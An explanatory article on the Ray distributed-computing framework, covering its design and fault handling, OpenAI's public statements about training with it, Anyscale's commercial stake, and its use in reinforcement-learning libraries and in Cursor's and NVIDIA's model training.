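# How OpenAI and other AI developers use Ray to train large models

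## What Ray is and why it was built

Ray is open-source software that lets one Python program run work on many machines. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote it for their own machine learning experiments, and AI companies, including OpenAI, have since used it to train large language models. It is now a project of the PyTorch Foundation, which also hosts the PyTorch machine learning library, and it supports more than a dozen kinds of AI chip, according to *Announcing the Special Interest Group (SIG) for Ray on Accelerators* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026). In a distributed training run, Ray handles orchestration, which means starting, placing, connecting and restarting the run's many processes.

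### Two kinds of training

Training a large model takes many machines, partly because the model does not fit on one chip. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they fill 350 gigabytes, several times the memory of any GPU then on sale, and training needs more memory for intermediate results. Edward Oakes, one of Ray's founding engineers, said on the podcast Talk Python To Me (2026) that some language models have to be split across many machines. Developers also divide the training text among many GPUs because a single GPU would take far too long to work through it.

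Pre-training is the first and longest phase, in which a model learns to predict text. In its simplest distributed form, every worker holds a copy of the model and receives a different slice of the data. Each worker uses its slice to compute gradients, which give the direction in which each parameter should change. The workers add their gradients together, an operation called allreduce, and apply the same update to every copy of the model. This step repeats many thousands of times. If the model is too big for one GPU, a group of GPUs holds each copy, but the process is otherwise the same. The work is very predictable, though one slow or failed machine holds up all the others.

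Reinforcement learning (RL) is much less regular. The model makes attempts at a task, something scores them, and training adjusts the model towards higher scores. One complete attempt is called a rollout. Producing rollouts requires a simulator or other environment, which often needs only ordinary processors, and inference, which means running the current model to choose each action. Learning from the rollouts is a separate job, usually done on GPUs. *Ray* (Moritz, Nishihara and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the software, notes that simulating a chess move may take a few milliseconds, while simulating a realistic road for a self-driving car may take minutes. The results of some simulations also determine whether the program should run more, so nobody can plan the full schedule in advance.

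### From Spark to Ray

Robert Nishihara and Philipp Moritz ran into this problem as students in Berkeley's RISELab, when they were trying to do RL research on Spark, a system from the lab's predecessor for processing large datasets. Oakes, who was a graduate student there, described using Spark for RL on Talk Python To Me as a square peg in a round hole. Spark divides a job into stages and assumes that all the tasks in a stage do the same computation and take about the same time. Neither assumption holds for RL. *A brief history of the Ray ecosystem* (Wang, 2024), slides by one of Ray's lead developers, dates the start of work on a replacement to 2016.

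*Real-Time Machine Learning* (Nishihara, Moritz and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test of the mismatch, in which the researchers trained a program to play an Atari game. The training alternated between running parallel simulations on CPUs and computing actions on GPUs, in tasks of about 7 milliseconds each. Their Spark version ran nine times slower than an ordinary single-threaded program because of Spark's overhead. Their prototype ran seven times faster than the single-threaded program, and so 63 times faster than Spark. The researchers favored Spark by assuming perfect parallelism on a GPU step that it could not naturally parallelize, but very short tasks are the workload for which Spark is least suited.

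Moritz and colleagues then presented the full system at the OSDI systems conference in 2018. They argued that research groups were building a new one-off system for each RL project because moving data between separate systems for simulation, inference and training would take too long. Ray instead offers two general building blocks, tasks and actors. A task is a function call that runs in another process and keeps no state afterwards, which suits a short simulation. An actor is a long-lived process that keeps its state between calls, which suits a model held in GPU memory.

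Ray had to schedule tasks quickly because each task is so short. A cluster of 200 machines with 32 cores each, running 5-millisecond tasks, completes 1.28 million tasks a second, and Ray has to assign each one to a machine. In the paper's throughput test, Ray passed 1 million tasks a second on 60 machines and 1.8 million on 100. These tasks were empty, so the test measured Ray's own overhead, and the paper notes that realistic jobs may scale less well.

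The comparison on evolution strategies is more telling. This RL method sends a policy (the rule a program uses to choose actions) to a pool of workers, tries many variations of it and combines the results. Each round involved roughly 10,000 tasks of 10 to 1,000 simulation steps, and the goal was to score 6,000 at controlling a simulated humanoid. The researchers compared Ray with a system that others had built specifically for this algorithm. The special-purpose system failed to complete at 2,048 cores, where results arrived faster than its main program could process them. The Ray version scaled to 8,192 cores and reached the target score in a median of 3.7 minutes, compared with a best published time of 10 minutes.

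Ray's version avoided the bottleneck with a tree of actors that combined results on their way to the main program. The rival system could have done the same with more engineering. The main difference was the amount of engineering required, since making the serial program parallel took changes to seven lines with Ray, while the special-purpose system had several hundred lines just for passing tasks and data between workers.

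Another experiment compared Ray with a highly tuned MPI program on proximal policy optimization, a common RL algorithm. MPI is a message-passing standard in which all processes typically run the same code on the same kind of machine. Ray finished sooner in every configuration and needed at most eight GPUs, while the MPI program needed one for every eight CPUs. Ray also cut costs by a factor of 4.5 because it could run the simulations on cheaper machines without GPUs. The model in this test took up about 350 kilobytes, a millionth the size of GPT-3.

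Ray had no such lead in lockstep training, the pattern that pre-training follows. It matched Horovod, a dedicated distributed-training tool, at training an image-recognition network, and came within 10% of TensorFlow's own distributed mode. The case for Ray in 2018 rested on jobs that mix different kinds of work.

### How a Ray program runs

Every Ray job has a driver, the main program that directs the other processes. When the driver calls a remote function, Ray immediately returns a future, a placeholder for a result that does not exist yet, and the driver carries on. It can pass that future into further calls, and Ray starts each call once its inputs are ready. To collect results, a program can call `ray.get`, which waits for everything requested, or `ray.wait`, which returns as soon as a chosen number of results are ready. With `ray.wait`, the program can use rollouts that finish quickly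 without waiting for the slow ones.

A scheduler decides where each piece of work runs. Tasks and actors can specify the CPUs and GPUs they need. In the design Moritz and colleagues describe, a request goes first to a scheduler on the same machine, and moves up to a global scheduler only if that machine is overloaded or lacks the right hardware. The global scheduler picks the machine with the shortest estimated wait, counting both the queue and the time to move the inputs there. Training often needs all its workers at once. For this, Ray's *Key Concepts* describes placement groups, which reserve either all the requested resources across several machines or none of them.

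Ray puts results in an object store, an area of shared memory on each machine. Processes on the same machine can read an object without copying it. If a task on another machine needs the object, Ray first copies it to that machine. Objects never change after they are created, so Ray doesn't have to keep copies consistent.

The remaining component is the Global Control Service (GCS). In 2018, under the name Global Control Store, it held the entire control state of the system, including the record of how each object was created. Wang writes that every task involved several messages to the GCS and other components, that recovery failed in many cases, and that the system became unstable under load. Ray 1.0, released in 2020, moved most of this record-keeping out of the GCS. Under the new design, described in *Ownership* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2021), the process that calls a task owns the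 result and keeps track of it. The GCS now manages cluster-level information, such as which nodes (machines) and actors exist and where they are. The figure of 1.8 million tasks a second therefore applies to the old design.

How Ray recovers from a failure depends on what was lost. If an object disappears with its machine, Ray looks for another copy. If it finds none, it reruns the task that produced the object, along with any earlier tasks whose results are also lost. According to Ray's *Object Fault Tolerance*, recovery requires that the tasks give the same output each time and that the object's owner still be alive. Ray can restart a failed actor on another machine, but it cannot reconstruct what the actor had in memory, so the program has to save checkpoints and reload them. By default, the GCS keeps its data in memory, and according to Ray's *GCS Fault Tolerance*, the whole cluster fails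 if the GCS does. If the GCS is backed by a durable database, running tasks and actors survive while it restarts, though Ray cannot create new actors in the meantime.

Moritz and colleagues report that they are often asked whether RL needs automatic recovery, since a program could ignore the occasional failed rollout. They answer that it makes programs easier to write and errors easier to reproduce, and that it lets users run on cheap cloud machines that the provider may take back at any moment.

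### A small example

Suppose an RL run on a language model uses four actors with one GPU each. Two are inference servers, which produce rollouts with the current model. The other two form the learner, which updates the model's weights, and each holds a full copy of the model.

1. The driver creates the four actors. Ray finds free GPUs and starts a process for each, and the GCS records where they are. The processes load the model from storage themselves.
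2. The driver sends each inference server a batch of prompts. The calls and the prompts pass through Ray, and two futures come back at once. The servers generate text on their own GPUs.
3. One server finishes early. Its rollouts go into the object store on its machine, and `ray.wait` returns. The driver starts tasks on idle CPUs to score this batch while the other server is still busy.
4. Once both batches have scores, the driver calls both learner actors and passes each a reference to one batch. Ray copies the data straight to the learner's machines, so the rollouts never travel through the driver.
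5. Each learner actor computes gradients from its batch. The two exchange gradients directly, GPU to GPU, and apply the same update. Ray carries only the call that began the step and a short reply at the end.
6. The driver tells the inference servers to fetch the new weights, and the loop returns to step 2. The weights can pass through the object store, but with a large model a direct transfer between GPUs is usually faster.

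If an inference server's machine fails during step 3, Ray can start a replacement, which must load the weights again. Losing a learner actor is more disruptive, because its partner cannot finish exchanging gradients alone. According to Ray's *Handling Failures and Node Preemption*, Ray Train, Ray's library for distributed training, responds by shutting down the workers and starting new ones. Training then resumes from the last checkpoint if the program has saved one. If the driver fails, all four actors normally stop too, because Ray ties an actor's lifetime to that of the process that created it, according to its documentation.

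### What Ray leaves to other software

Ray does not itself compute the model's updates. In the example that happens in step 5, and other software does the work.

| Layer | Typical software | Its part in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Kubernetes or Slurm | Allocates machines with four free GPUs |
| Processes | Ray | Starts the actors, carries calls and rollouts, restarts what fails |
| Mathematics | PyTorch or JAX | Runs the model, computes gradients and new weights |
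| Collective communication | NVIDIA's NCCL library | Adds up gradients across the learner's GPUs |

Commercial clouds usually manage their machines with Kubernetes, and research supercomputers often use Slurm. An add-on called KubeRay lets Kubernetes start a Ray cluster and check its health. Ray was intended from the start to leave the mathematics to other software, and Moritz and colleagues write that a framework like Ray should work with existing libraries for implementing neural networks.

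The boundary between Ray and collective communication (direct exchange of data among many GPUs) is more a matter of speed. The 2018 experiments sent gradients through Ray, and on 16 machines it completed an allreduce of one gigabyte in about 1.2 seconds, half the time a popular MPI implementation took. But Wang points out that individual GPU operations last only hundreds of microseconds, while Ray's overhead for each task can approach a millisecond. If Ray were in the innermost loop, the GPUs could spend more time waiting than calculating.

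### Anyscale and the lull in reinforcement learning

Nishihara and Moritz founded Anyscale in 2019 with two Berkeley professors, Ion Stoica and Michael I. Jordan, to build a business around Ray. In *Founders of Open Source Project Ray Launch Anyscale with $20.6M in Funding*, Nishihara (2019) named Amazon, Microsoft, Ant Financial and Intel as companies already using the software. BigDATAwire's *Anyscale Nabs $100M, Unleashes Parallel, Serverless Computing in the Cloud* (2021) reported that Anyscale had raised another $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Anyscale sells a managed service for running Ray, so it profits from Ray's reputation. This matters here because so many accounts of Ray's use come from Anyscale's staff or its conference.

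RL, the work for which the students had designed Ray, then went out of fashion. Oakes, who now works at Anyscale, recalled on Talk Python To Me that RLlib, Ray's RL library, was by far its most successful library in the early years and then "petered out for a while". RL in that period meant robotics or game-playing systems such as DeepMind's AlphaGo, and had very little to do with language models. By Oakes's account, RL stalled and people came to see it as impractical, until ChatGPT showed in late 2022 what it could do for a language model. He gave no usage figures, so it is hard to judge how far RL's use fell. He also said that during the lull OpenAI and others were using Ray to train large language models.

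## What OpenAI said about Ray in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI's public account of Ray consists of two onstage interviews at Ray Summit, Anyscale's annual conference. Anyscale's chief executive, Robert Nishihara, interviewed two OpenAI co-founders there, Greg Brockman in August 2022 and John Schulman in September 2023. Neither co-founder gave much technical detail.

### Greg Brockman at Ray Summit 2022

Ray's forum announcement (2022) dates the summit to August 23 and 24, 2022, and lists Brockman as a keynote speaker. Brockman appeared on the first day. In Anyscale's August 24 press release, *Ray Summit, the Industry Event for Scalable AI, Unveils New Innovations* (2022), Nishihara recalls hearing from OpenAI on Day 1.

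"We're using Ray to train our largest models," Brockman said, as VentureBeat reported from the summit, adding that Ray had helped OpenAI reach "a pretty unprecedented scale". BigDATAwire's *AnyScale Bolsters Ray, the Super-Scalable Framework Used to Train ChatGPT* (2023) quotes the same remark in slightly different words, so at least one outlet must have edited it, but the substance is the same.

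According to Anyscale's *Ray Summit 2022 Stories* (2023), a blog post published with the recording, Brockman had looked at many tools for building machine learning systems at scale. OpenAI was rewriting its platform and chose Ray as the foundation for the distributed systems part. The post does not name the other tools or say when the rewrite happened.

Datadog's undated talk *Scaling AI Infrastructure at OpenAI* apparently predates the rewrite. In it, a member of OpenAI's infrastructure team describes a layer of "experiment frameworks" between libraries such as PyTorch and the machines. OpenAI had built its own, called Rapid and Rcall, and the speaker mentions Ray only as one of the alternatives. If the talk does predate the rewrite, OpenAI later began using outside software for at least part of this layer.

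Brockman's stated reasons for using Ray were that it was developer-friendly and that OpenAI did not have to maintain it. "When something goes wrong, we can complain on GitHub," he said, referring to the site where Ray's developers publish code and take bug reports. He said an engineer would then work on the problem. He did not claim in any of the quoted remarks that Ray made training faster than a rival tool would. That fits the 2018 experiments, in which Ray had no lead in lockstep training.

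Brockman said OpenAI's use of Ray "really started" with large-model training, according to BigDATAwire. OpenAI then began using Ray for data processing and for scheduling work across machines, because it was convenient to run such jobs on Ray and "not have to think very hard". The Berkeley students had built Ray for irregular RL experiments, which are quite unlike large-model training.

Neither outlet quotes Brockman naming a model, giving a number of machines or explaining which processes Ray controlled. BigDATAwire writes that OpenAI's training system had thousands of CPUs, GPUs and other components, but does not attribute the figure to Brockman.

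### How Cohere trained with Ray in 2022

Cohere, which develops language models, gave more detail at the same summit. Its engineers presented FAX, their training framework, which ran on Google's TPU v4 chips. FAX used JAX for the mathematics, particularly JAX's pjit function, which divides one computation among many chips. Ray distributed and scheduled work across the hosts, the ordinary computers that the TPUs are attached to, and managed the code and software packages on each host.

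Anyscale describes one training step as follows:

1. Ray's head node, the machine that coordinates the cluster, prepares a batch of text and splits it to match the layout of the TPUs.
2. It schedules a remote function on the workers and passes each one its share of the batch.
3. Each worker feeds its share into the training function, which runs across all the TPUs together.
4. The function returns the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions were, and the loss travels back to the host machine.

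In the program, all this fits on one line, `loss = ray.get(worker.train.remote(batch))`. Waiting for the result with `ray.get` suits the lockstep of pre-training.

This division of labor also means that Ray carries only a small share of the data traffic. If a batch contains two million tokens (words or pieces of words) at four bytes each, Ray has to deliver 8 megabytes, while GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes. The parameters can stay on the chips from one step to the next, and the chips exchange intermediate results inside the training function without involving Ray.

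In another talk, Hao Zhang, a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, presented Alpa, a compiler that Berkeley developed mainly with Anyscale. Engineers usually work out by hand which operations to split across several chips and which parts of a model to place on different chips. Alpa searches for a good arrangement automatically, then runs the divided model on Ray.

Both designs are examples of what "training with Ray" could mean in 2022. Neither is evidence of how OpenAI's system worked.

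### John Schulman at Ray Summit 2023

Schulman spoke in the opening keynote session on September 18, 2023. Anyscale's *Keynote, Day 1* introduces him as the leader of a team working on ChatGPT and on RL from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers people prefer.

The available account of Schulman's remarks is Video Highlight's *ChatGPT Creator John Schulman on OpenAI*, a machine-made summary of the recording. It garbles names, turning GPT-4 into "GBD4", so it is a guide to the topics he discussed but not to his exact words. According to the summary, the conversation covered distributed training and model parallelism (splitting one model across several chips), and Ray was a crucial component for communication within OpenAI's systems. The summary also has Schulman saying that internal libraries tend to be badly maintained and documented, which led OpenAI to prefer an established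 tool.

"Communication" here could mean only the calls and replies that pass between processes, as in Cohere's training step, or it could also include the much heavier exchange of gradients and intermediate results between GPUs. The first is more likely, since Ray's overhead makes it a poor fit for the heavier exchange. But the summary doesn't rule out the second, and Ray's creators did send gradients through Ray in 2018.

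Schulman's argument about documentation is similar to Brockman's about maintenance. As a doctoral student, Schulman wrote his own library for training neural networks because an existing one, Theano, was slow to compile. Google released TensorFlow shortly after he started, and it overshadowed his project. He valued what he had learned from the work, according to Video Highlight, but a company that trains large models has to keep such a library working for years and explain it to every new engineer.

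### From "our largest models" to ChatGPT and GPT-3

Other people made Brockman's claim stronger as they repeated it, starting with the first news report. VentureBeat put his words under a subheading stating that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on Ray, although it did not quote him saying so.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, accounts of OpenAI's use of Ray began to focus on ChatGPT. BigDATAwire's February 2023 article put ChatGPT in the headline and said, in the outlet's own words, that the models OpenAI trained with Ray included "those powering ChatGPT". Nishihara made the same claim a few weeks later, telling SiliconANGLE (2023) that companies like OpenAI used Ray to train models "like ChatGPT". An Anyscale sales page says, "Did you know? ChatGPT was trained on Ray."

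The claim about ChatGPT is probably true. OpenAI began collecting data for a chat model in early 2022, according to Video Highlight, so the work was under way when Brockman said OpenAI was training its largest models with Ray. Schulman, who led the ChatGPT team, still described Ray as important a year later. It is unclear which stages of training the claim covers, since a chat model goes through pre-training and then several others, including RL.

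Another version, which originated in a glossary on Anyscale's website, names GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The timing fits here too. According to the same summary of Schulman's talk, excitement about GPT-4 inside OpenAI had delayed ChatGPT's release, so GPT-4 already existed in some form within about three months of Brockman's appearance. It may well be one of the "largest models" Brockman had in mind, though he is not on record as naming it.

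The claim that OpenAI used Ray to train GPT-3 is harder to support. Brockman spoke two years after GPT-3's release and used the present tense. Ray 1.0 came out in September 2020, after GPT-3. OpenAI could have used an earlier version, but no public statement places the platform rewrite before GPT-3.

The most direct source for GPT-3 is Edward Oakes, the Anyscale engineer, who said on Talk Python To Me in 2026 that OpenAI had trained "at least 3" with Ray but that he was "not actually sure about 4". Oakes has worked on Ray since about 2019 and may have had direct knowledge, but he did not explain how he knew. He was surest about GPT-3, the model for which the dates offer the least support. He may also have meant the wider GPT-3 family, which includes GPT-3.5.

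The podcast's host opened by stating this as certain, telling listeners that OpenAI "didn't roll their own orchestration layer" when it trained GPT-3. Yet OpenAI had at some point built Rapid and Rcall for much the same purpose. Cloudera, which was promoting its own product for running Ray, made the broadest claim, writing that OpenAI had used Ray to train "each release of the GPT models", but no statement from OpenAI supports that.

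OpenAI said in August 2022 that it was using Ray to train its largest models and for other distributed work. In September 2023, it said Ray was an important part of its systems.

### What Anyscale stood to gain

Anyscale had a strong commercial interest in Brockman's appearance. On the same day, it announced Ray 2.0, new features for its paid platform and another $99 million of investment, according to *Anyscale Unveils Ray 2.0 and Anyscale Innovations at Ray Summit 2022* (2022), published by Intel Capital, one of the investors. A guest at a vendor's conference is also unlikely to dwell on the product's faults, which may be why the published accounts of the two conversations contain no serious complaint about Ray.

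In November 2023, Anyscale used OpenAI's name in a paid notice in the technology newsletter TLDR, *OpenAI, Uber, and Cohere all run on the same modern AI infrastructure* (2023). The headline continues "and so can you", and the text invites readers to get started with the Anyscale Platform. The notice blurs the distinction between Ray, the free software that these companies all used, and Anyscale's paid service. Brockman's remark about complaining on GitHub sounds like one from a user of the free software, and he is not quoted as saying that OpenAI paid Anyscale for anything.

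Anyscale was also competing with OpenAI by then. In the newsletter notice, it offers a service for running and fine-tuning open models. On the sales page where it credits Ray with ChatGPT, it promises batch inference up to six times cheaper than OpenAI's.

Brockman's statement is still credible. He was publicly describing his own company's practice, his colleagues could have contradicted him, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate its dependence on someone else's software. Anyscale's interest gives more reason to doubt the later versions, which are more specific than anything OpenAI is quoted as saying.

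### OpenAI and Ray since 2023

No public OpenAI statement, paper or job advertisement from 2024 to 2026 appears to name Ray. Most of these omissions are weak evidence that OpenAI stopped using it. The advertisement for *Research Engineer, Data Processing (Foundations)*, from the time of GPT-4o, covers the kind of data work that Brockman said had moved onto Ray, but it names no software. The advertisement for *Software Engineer, Distributed Data Systems*, on the robotics team, names none either. The one for *Software Engineer, Data Infrastructure* is a little more informative, because it describes a data platform built on Spark, Kafka, Flink and Airflow without mentioning Ray.

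OpenAI's long article *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (May 2026) describes the network that connects the company's training machines. A single network failure used to crash many training jobs and force a restart from a checkpoint. OpenAI and its partners designed a protocol that spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and routes around broken links within microseconds, so most such failures no longer stop the job. The article never mentions Ray, but it covers a lower layer of the system and could easily have left out orchestration.

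The most suggestive document is OpenAI's job advertisement *Training, Process Management Engineer*, posted in March 2026. It describes a team that develops a "distributed OS" for launching, coordinating and supervising the processes in a training run. This software sits between the training frameworks above it and the research infrastructure below, as Ray does at other companies. OpenAI wants engineers to work mainly in Rust, whereas Ray's core is written in C++. It expects the system to serve individual researchers as well as runs on hundreds of thousands or millions of machines and accelerators, and it warns applicants that "Out-of-the-box approaches often don't work."

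This differs sharply from 2022, when Brockman was pleased to have a tool that someone else maintained. OpenAI may have replaced Ray for its largest runs, kept it for some jobs, or built the new system around parts of it. The advertisement is compatible with all three.

OpenAI has also become less prominent in Ray's publicity. *Ray Summit 2026* (Philip Wang, 2026), Anyscale's recap of the conference, summarizes talks by NVIDIA and Microsoft AI but none by OpenAI. A promotion in Turing Post for Anyscale's free Ray course names Cursor, Perplexity, Apple and xAI as users. Anyscale can now cite other well-known companies, and several of them have explained their use of Ray in far more detail than OpenAI has.

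## How reinforcement learning spread Ray to other developers, 2023 to 2026

When ChatGPT renewed interest in RL, developers of language models faced the same mix of long and short jobs that had led to Ray's creation. By 2026, Ray was the most common orchestration software in open-source RL libraries, and Cursor and NVIDIA had described in detail how they trained with it.

### One pass through the loop

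Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at fixing software bugs. One pass through the RL loop goes like this:

1. The inference servers receive a batch of bug reports and start several attempts at each.
2. The model reads code, edits files and runs tests by calling tools. An environment, usually an isolated copy of the codebase on a machine without GPUs, carries out each call and returns the output.
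3. When an attempt ends, a grader scores it, for example by running further tests or by asking another model to judge the code.
4. The learner compares the attempts at each bug. It makes the choices in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.
5. The learner sends its new weights to the inference servers, and the loop begins again.

These stages need very different amounts of hardware. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an RL run that used roughly 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks and produced more than 100 million rollouts. The ratio of inference GPUs to learner GPUs varied between 3.9 and 5.4 during the run. These figures are evidence about the workload, regardless of which orchestration software Beam's developers used.

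Each component can be a separate Ray actor, so a developer can add inference servers without changing the learner. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of RL libraries, gives this as a main reason for Ray's popularity.

In *Ray Project Update*, a set of Anyscale slides for a 2026 PyTorch conference, Niederfahrenhorst reduces the pattern to two actors, a trainer on one type of GPU and a generator on another. The driver calls the trainer to run training, passes the trainer's weights to the generator and calls the generator to produce rollouts. It does all this without waiting for results, so the two actors can work at the same time. The example doesn't return the rollouts to the trainer, which a real program needs to do. One extra line of code sends the weights directly between GPUs, using a Ray feature that was still in alpha testing.

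### What one slow rollout costs

A system might have eight inference servers, each working on one rollout. Seven rollouts take 2 minutes each, and the eighth takes 10 because the model keeps rerunning tests. The learner has its own GPUs and needs 3 minutes for an update.

In a synchronous system, the learner waits for the whole batch and the servers then wait for the new weights, so each step takes 13 minutes. The servers work for only 24 of their combined 104 minutes, and the learner is idle for 10 minutes of each step.

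In asynchronous RL, a server starts another rollout as soon as it finishes one, and the learner updates the model whenever eight finished rollouts are waiting. If one rollout in eight is still slow, rollouts take 3 minutes on average, so the servers finish eight every 3 minutes. That is just enough to keep the learner busy, and the system updates the model every 3 minutes instead of every 13. But the learner makes three or four updates during a 10-minute rollout, so by the time that rollout finishes, the model that generated it is three or four versions old.

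In real runs the waits can be much longer. Hugging Face gives the example of a 32-billion-parameter model generating a batch of 512 rollouts, eight attempts at each of 64 prompts. At 32,000 tokens per rollout, the batch takes about 3.7 hours on one H100 GPU and 28 minutes on eight. Attempts at the same prompt can range from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, and the learner cannot compare them until the longest one ends.

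Developers can limit the harm from old rollouts by discarding any that are too many updates behind, or by capping the number of batches waiting in the queue. They can also weight each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that produced it. If the old model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.3, the token gets a weight of 1.5. Libraries usually cap this ratio because extreme values make the updates erratic.

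How much staleness a run can tolerate depends on the task. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLAX*, using an RL system they built at Apple for Google's TPU chips. When they raised the maximum age of rollouts from 16 updates to 32, the average step time fell from 75 seconds to 45, and the model still improved about as much per step. But in a test with a smaller model and ten training samples, high staleness slowed learning.

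### How many libraries use Ray

"Nearly every open-source RL framework is built on Ray," Niederfahrenhorst writes on a slide that lists ten libraries, eight of which use Ray as the orchestrator. Hugging Face surveyed 16 libraries designed for asynchronous RL and found that eight use Ray. Hugging Face has less reason than Anyscale to exaggerate Ray's reach, because it maintains TRL, a library that does not use Ray. The table compares the two sources on the ten libraries in Anyscale's list.

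| Library | Developer or basis | Niederfahrenhorst | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl | ByteDance | Ray | Ray |
| NeMo-RL | NVIDIA | Ray | Ray |
| ROLL | Alibaba | Ray | Ray |
| slime | Z.ai | Ray | Ray |
| SkyRL | UC Berkeley | Ray | Ray, with some plain Python |
| AReaL | Ant Group | Ray | Plain Python, with Ray optional |
| OpenRLHF | Open-source project | Ray | Not in the survey |
| RAGEN | Uses verl | Ray | Not in the survey |
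| Prime RL | Prime Intellect | None listed | Plain Python |
| TRL | Hugging Face | None listed | Not among the 16 |

The two lists together cover 19 libraries. Ten use Ray and an eleventh, AReaL, can use it, so "nearly every" is an overstatement. RAGEN runs on verl, so it hardly counts as a separate choice of Ray. But a plain count understates the importance of verl, which had about 19,700 stars on GitHub in March 2026, more than twice as many as any other library in Hugging Face's survey.

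Papers by users of these libraries confirm two of the entries. *CTRL* (2026) presents a way to run rollouts and training on the same GPUs at the same time. Its developers built it on verl and use Ray to place the processes. *Thomson* (2026) reports RL with NeMo-RL on a Ray cluster that uses separate machines for training and generating rollouts.

*Motif 3* (2026) suggests that a team can end up running Ray because its chosen RL library uses it, without comparing Ray with its rivals. Motif's developers used their own software for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. For RL they chose NeMo-RL, which uses Ray to manage both training and rollouts. They connected their existing model code to NeMo-RL so that they would not have to maintain a second version of the model.

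The libraries without Ray mostly use Python's built-in tools for running several tasks at once. Hugging Face notes that Ray adds a scheduler, object store and dashboard that someone has to operate. A team whose hardware setup rarely changes may find plain Python easier to debug.

### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released its coding model Composer in October 2025. In the announcement, Cursor said it had built custom infrastructure with PyTorch and Ray for asynchronous RL and had scaled training to thousands of NVIDIA GPUs.

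Five months later, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) still named Ray and explained how Cursor used it. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters, continued its pre-training on code, and then ran RL on programming tasks. The RL system has four separate services, for training, environments, inference and evaluation, and the report mentions Ray only in the training service.

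Inside that service, a central program tracks every rollout from start to finish and schedules new ones to balance speed against staleness. Ray's object store holds finished rollouts until the learner is ready and moves them to disk if a machine runs short of memory. Cursor can change the code during a run by letting each actor finish its current requests and then replacing it.

The rest of the loop runs on other systems:

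- **Environments:** Cursor's own platform, Anyrun, gives each rollout a virtual machine. One Anyrun cluster can start more than 500 of these a second and manage hundreds of thousands.
- **Inference:** A partner company, Fireworks AI, runs the model on clusters in the United States and Europe.
- **New weights:** After each training step, the learner uploads only the changes to cloud storage, and each inference cluster downloads them. The changes come to a handful of gigabytes, while the full model would fill about a terabyte even at one byte per parameter.

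Inference servers can switch to new weights in the middle of a rollout, so that its later tokens come from a more recent model.

In its summary of a talk about the first Composer, AI Engineer instead lists Ray under inference, as the software that generates and coordinates rollouts. Cursor may have rearranged the system between versions, or the two accounts may describe the same arrangement, since Composer 2's training service directs the rollouts even though Fireworks runs them.

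This separation helped Cursor keep training during failures. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes many partial or full outages of the environment and inference services that did not stop the training job. Ray was only partly responsible, because much of the resilience came from keeping those services outside the training job.

### NVIDIA's Nemotron models

NVIDIA ran more of the RL loop on Ray. Its earlier RL system, described in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), alternated between inference and training on the same 576 GPUs. The successor, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), ran RL asynchronously on up to 1,000 GPUs. The learner, inference servers, environments and models that judged answers all ran on one Ray cluster, on machines that Slurm allocated.

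Training for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion for each token, ran this design on more than 3,000 GPUs. At that scale, the GCS, which tracks Ray's nodes and actors, became a bottleneck. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the GCS runs on a single thread and could not keep up when a huge number of actors tried to register at once. Startup took 25 to 49 minutes and sometimes failed.

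NVIDIA's engineers eliminated 40% of the registrations, partly by turning short-lived actors into tasks. Anyscale fixed the underlying problems in Ray 2.55. Slurm also slowed startup because the launch script contacted it separately for every machine. The engineers reduced this to a single request. With this and the Ray changes, startup took about 10 minutes.

The placement of workers also mattered. Nemotron 3 Ultra is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many specialized subnetworks. These subnetworks sit on different GPUs, so the GPUs exchange data constantly. In NVIDIA's GB200 systems, a fast connection called NVLink joins the 72 GPUs in a rack, while traffic between racks travels over a slower network.

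Ray gives machines random identifiers that don't show which rack they are in, and NeMo-RL did not supply that information, so groups of GPUs that belonged together could end up in different racks. The engineers made each machine register its rack with Ray and then sorted the workers by rack. Correcting this weakness in placement raised throughput by 20%. In Anyscale's recap of its 2026 conference, Philip Wang reports a gain of 13%, but for the newer GB300 hardware, so both figures may be right.

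Even with asynchronous RL, a few very long rollouts could hold up a step, because NVIDIA allowed rollouts to lag by only one update. NVIDIA made inference 1.46 times faster by having the model predict several tokens ahead and then check them together, which helped the longest rollouts most.

The inference software accounted for 56% of software failures, and the environments and tools for 36%. NVIDIA was still working on a way to restart a single inference server or environment without restarting the whole job.

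NVIDIA works with Anyscale to promote Ray on its hardware, so its choice of Ray is not an impartial endorsement. But its technical report discusses Ray's problems much more openly than the published accounts of OpenAI's conference appearances do.

Wang says Periodic Labs, which trains models to do scientific research, also uses Ray for orchestration, although its rollouts can take days because they include physical experiments.

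### Systems that use something else

In October 2025, Meta's PyTorch team introduced Monarch, the most direct alternative to Ray. Like Ray, it lets one Python program direct actors on many machines, but it arranges the actors in grids so that the program can address all the GPUs in a cluster, or any slice of them, with one call. Its core is written in Rust.

In PyTorch's traditional approach, every machine runs a copy of the same script and must decide what to do based on limited information about the job. *Introducing PyTorch Monarch* (PyTorch, 2025) argues that this is hard to program when parts of the job run at different speeds or fail. Meta had 419 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, about one every three hours. Ray already offered a single controlling program, so this argument does not explain why Meta needed a new system. Hugging Face's survey suggests a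 reason by describing Monarch as designed specifically for PyTorch and GPUs, whereas Ray is a general-purpose system.

Meta tested Monarch's fault handling on 240 GPUs by causing repeated failures. Recovery was 60% faster than restarting the whole job through Slurm. The announcement does not compare Monarch with Ray.

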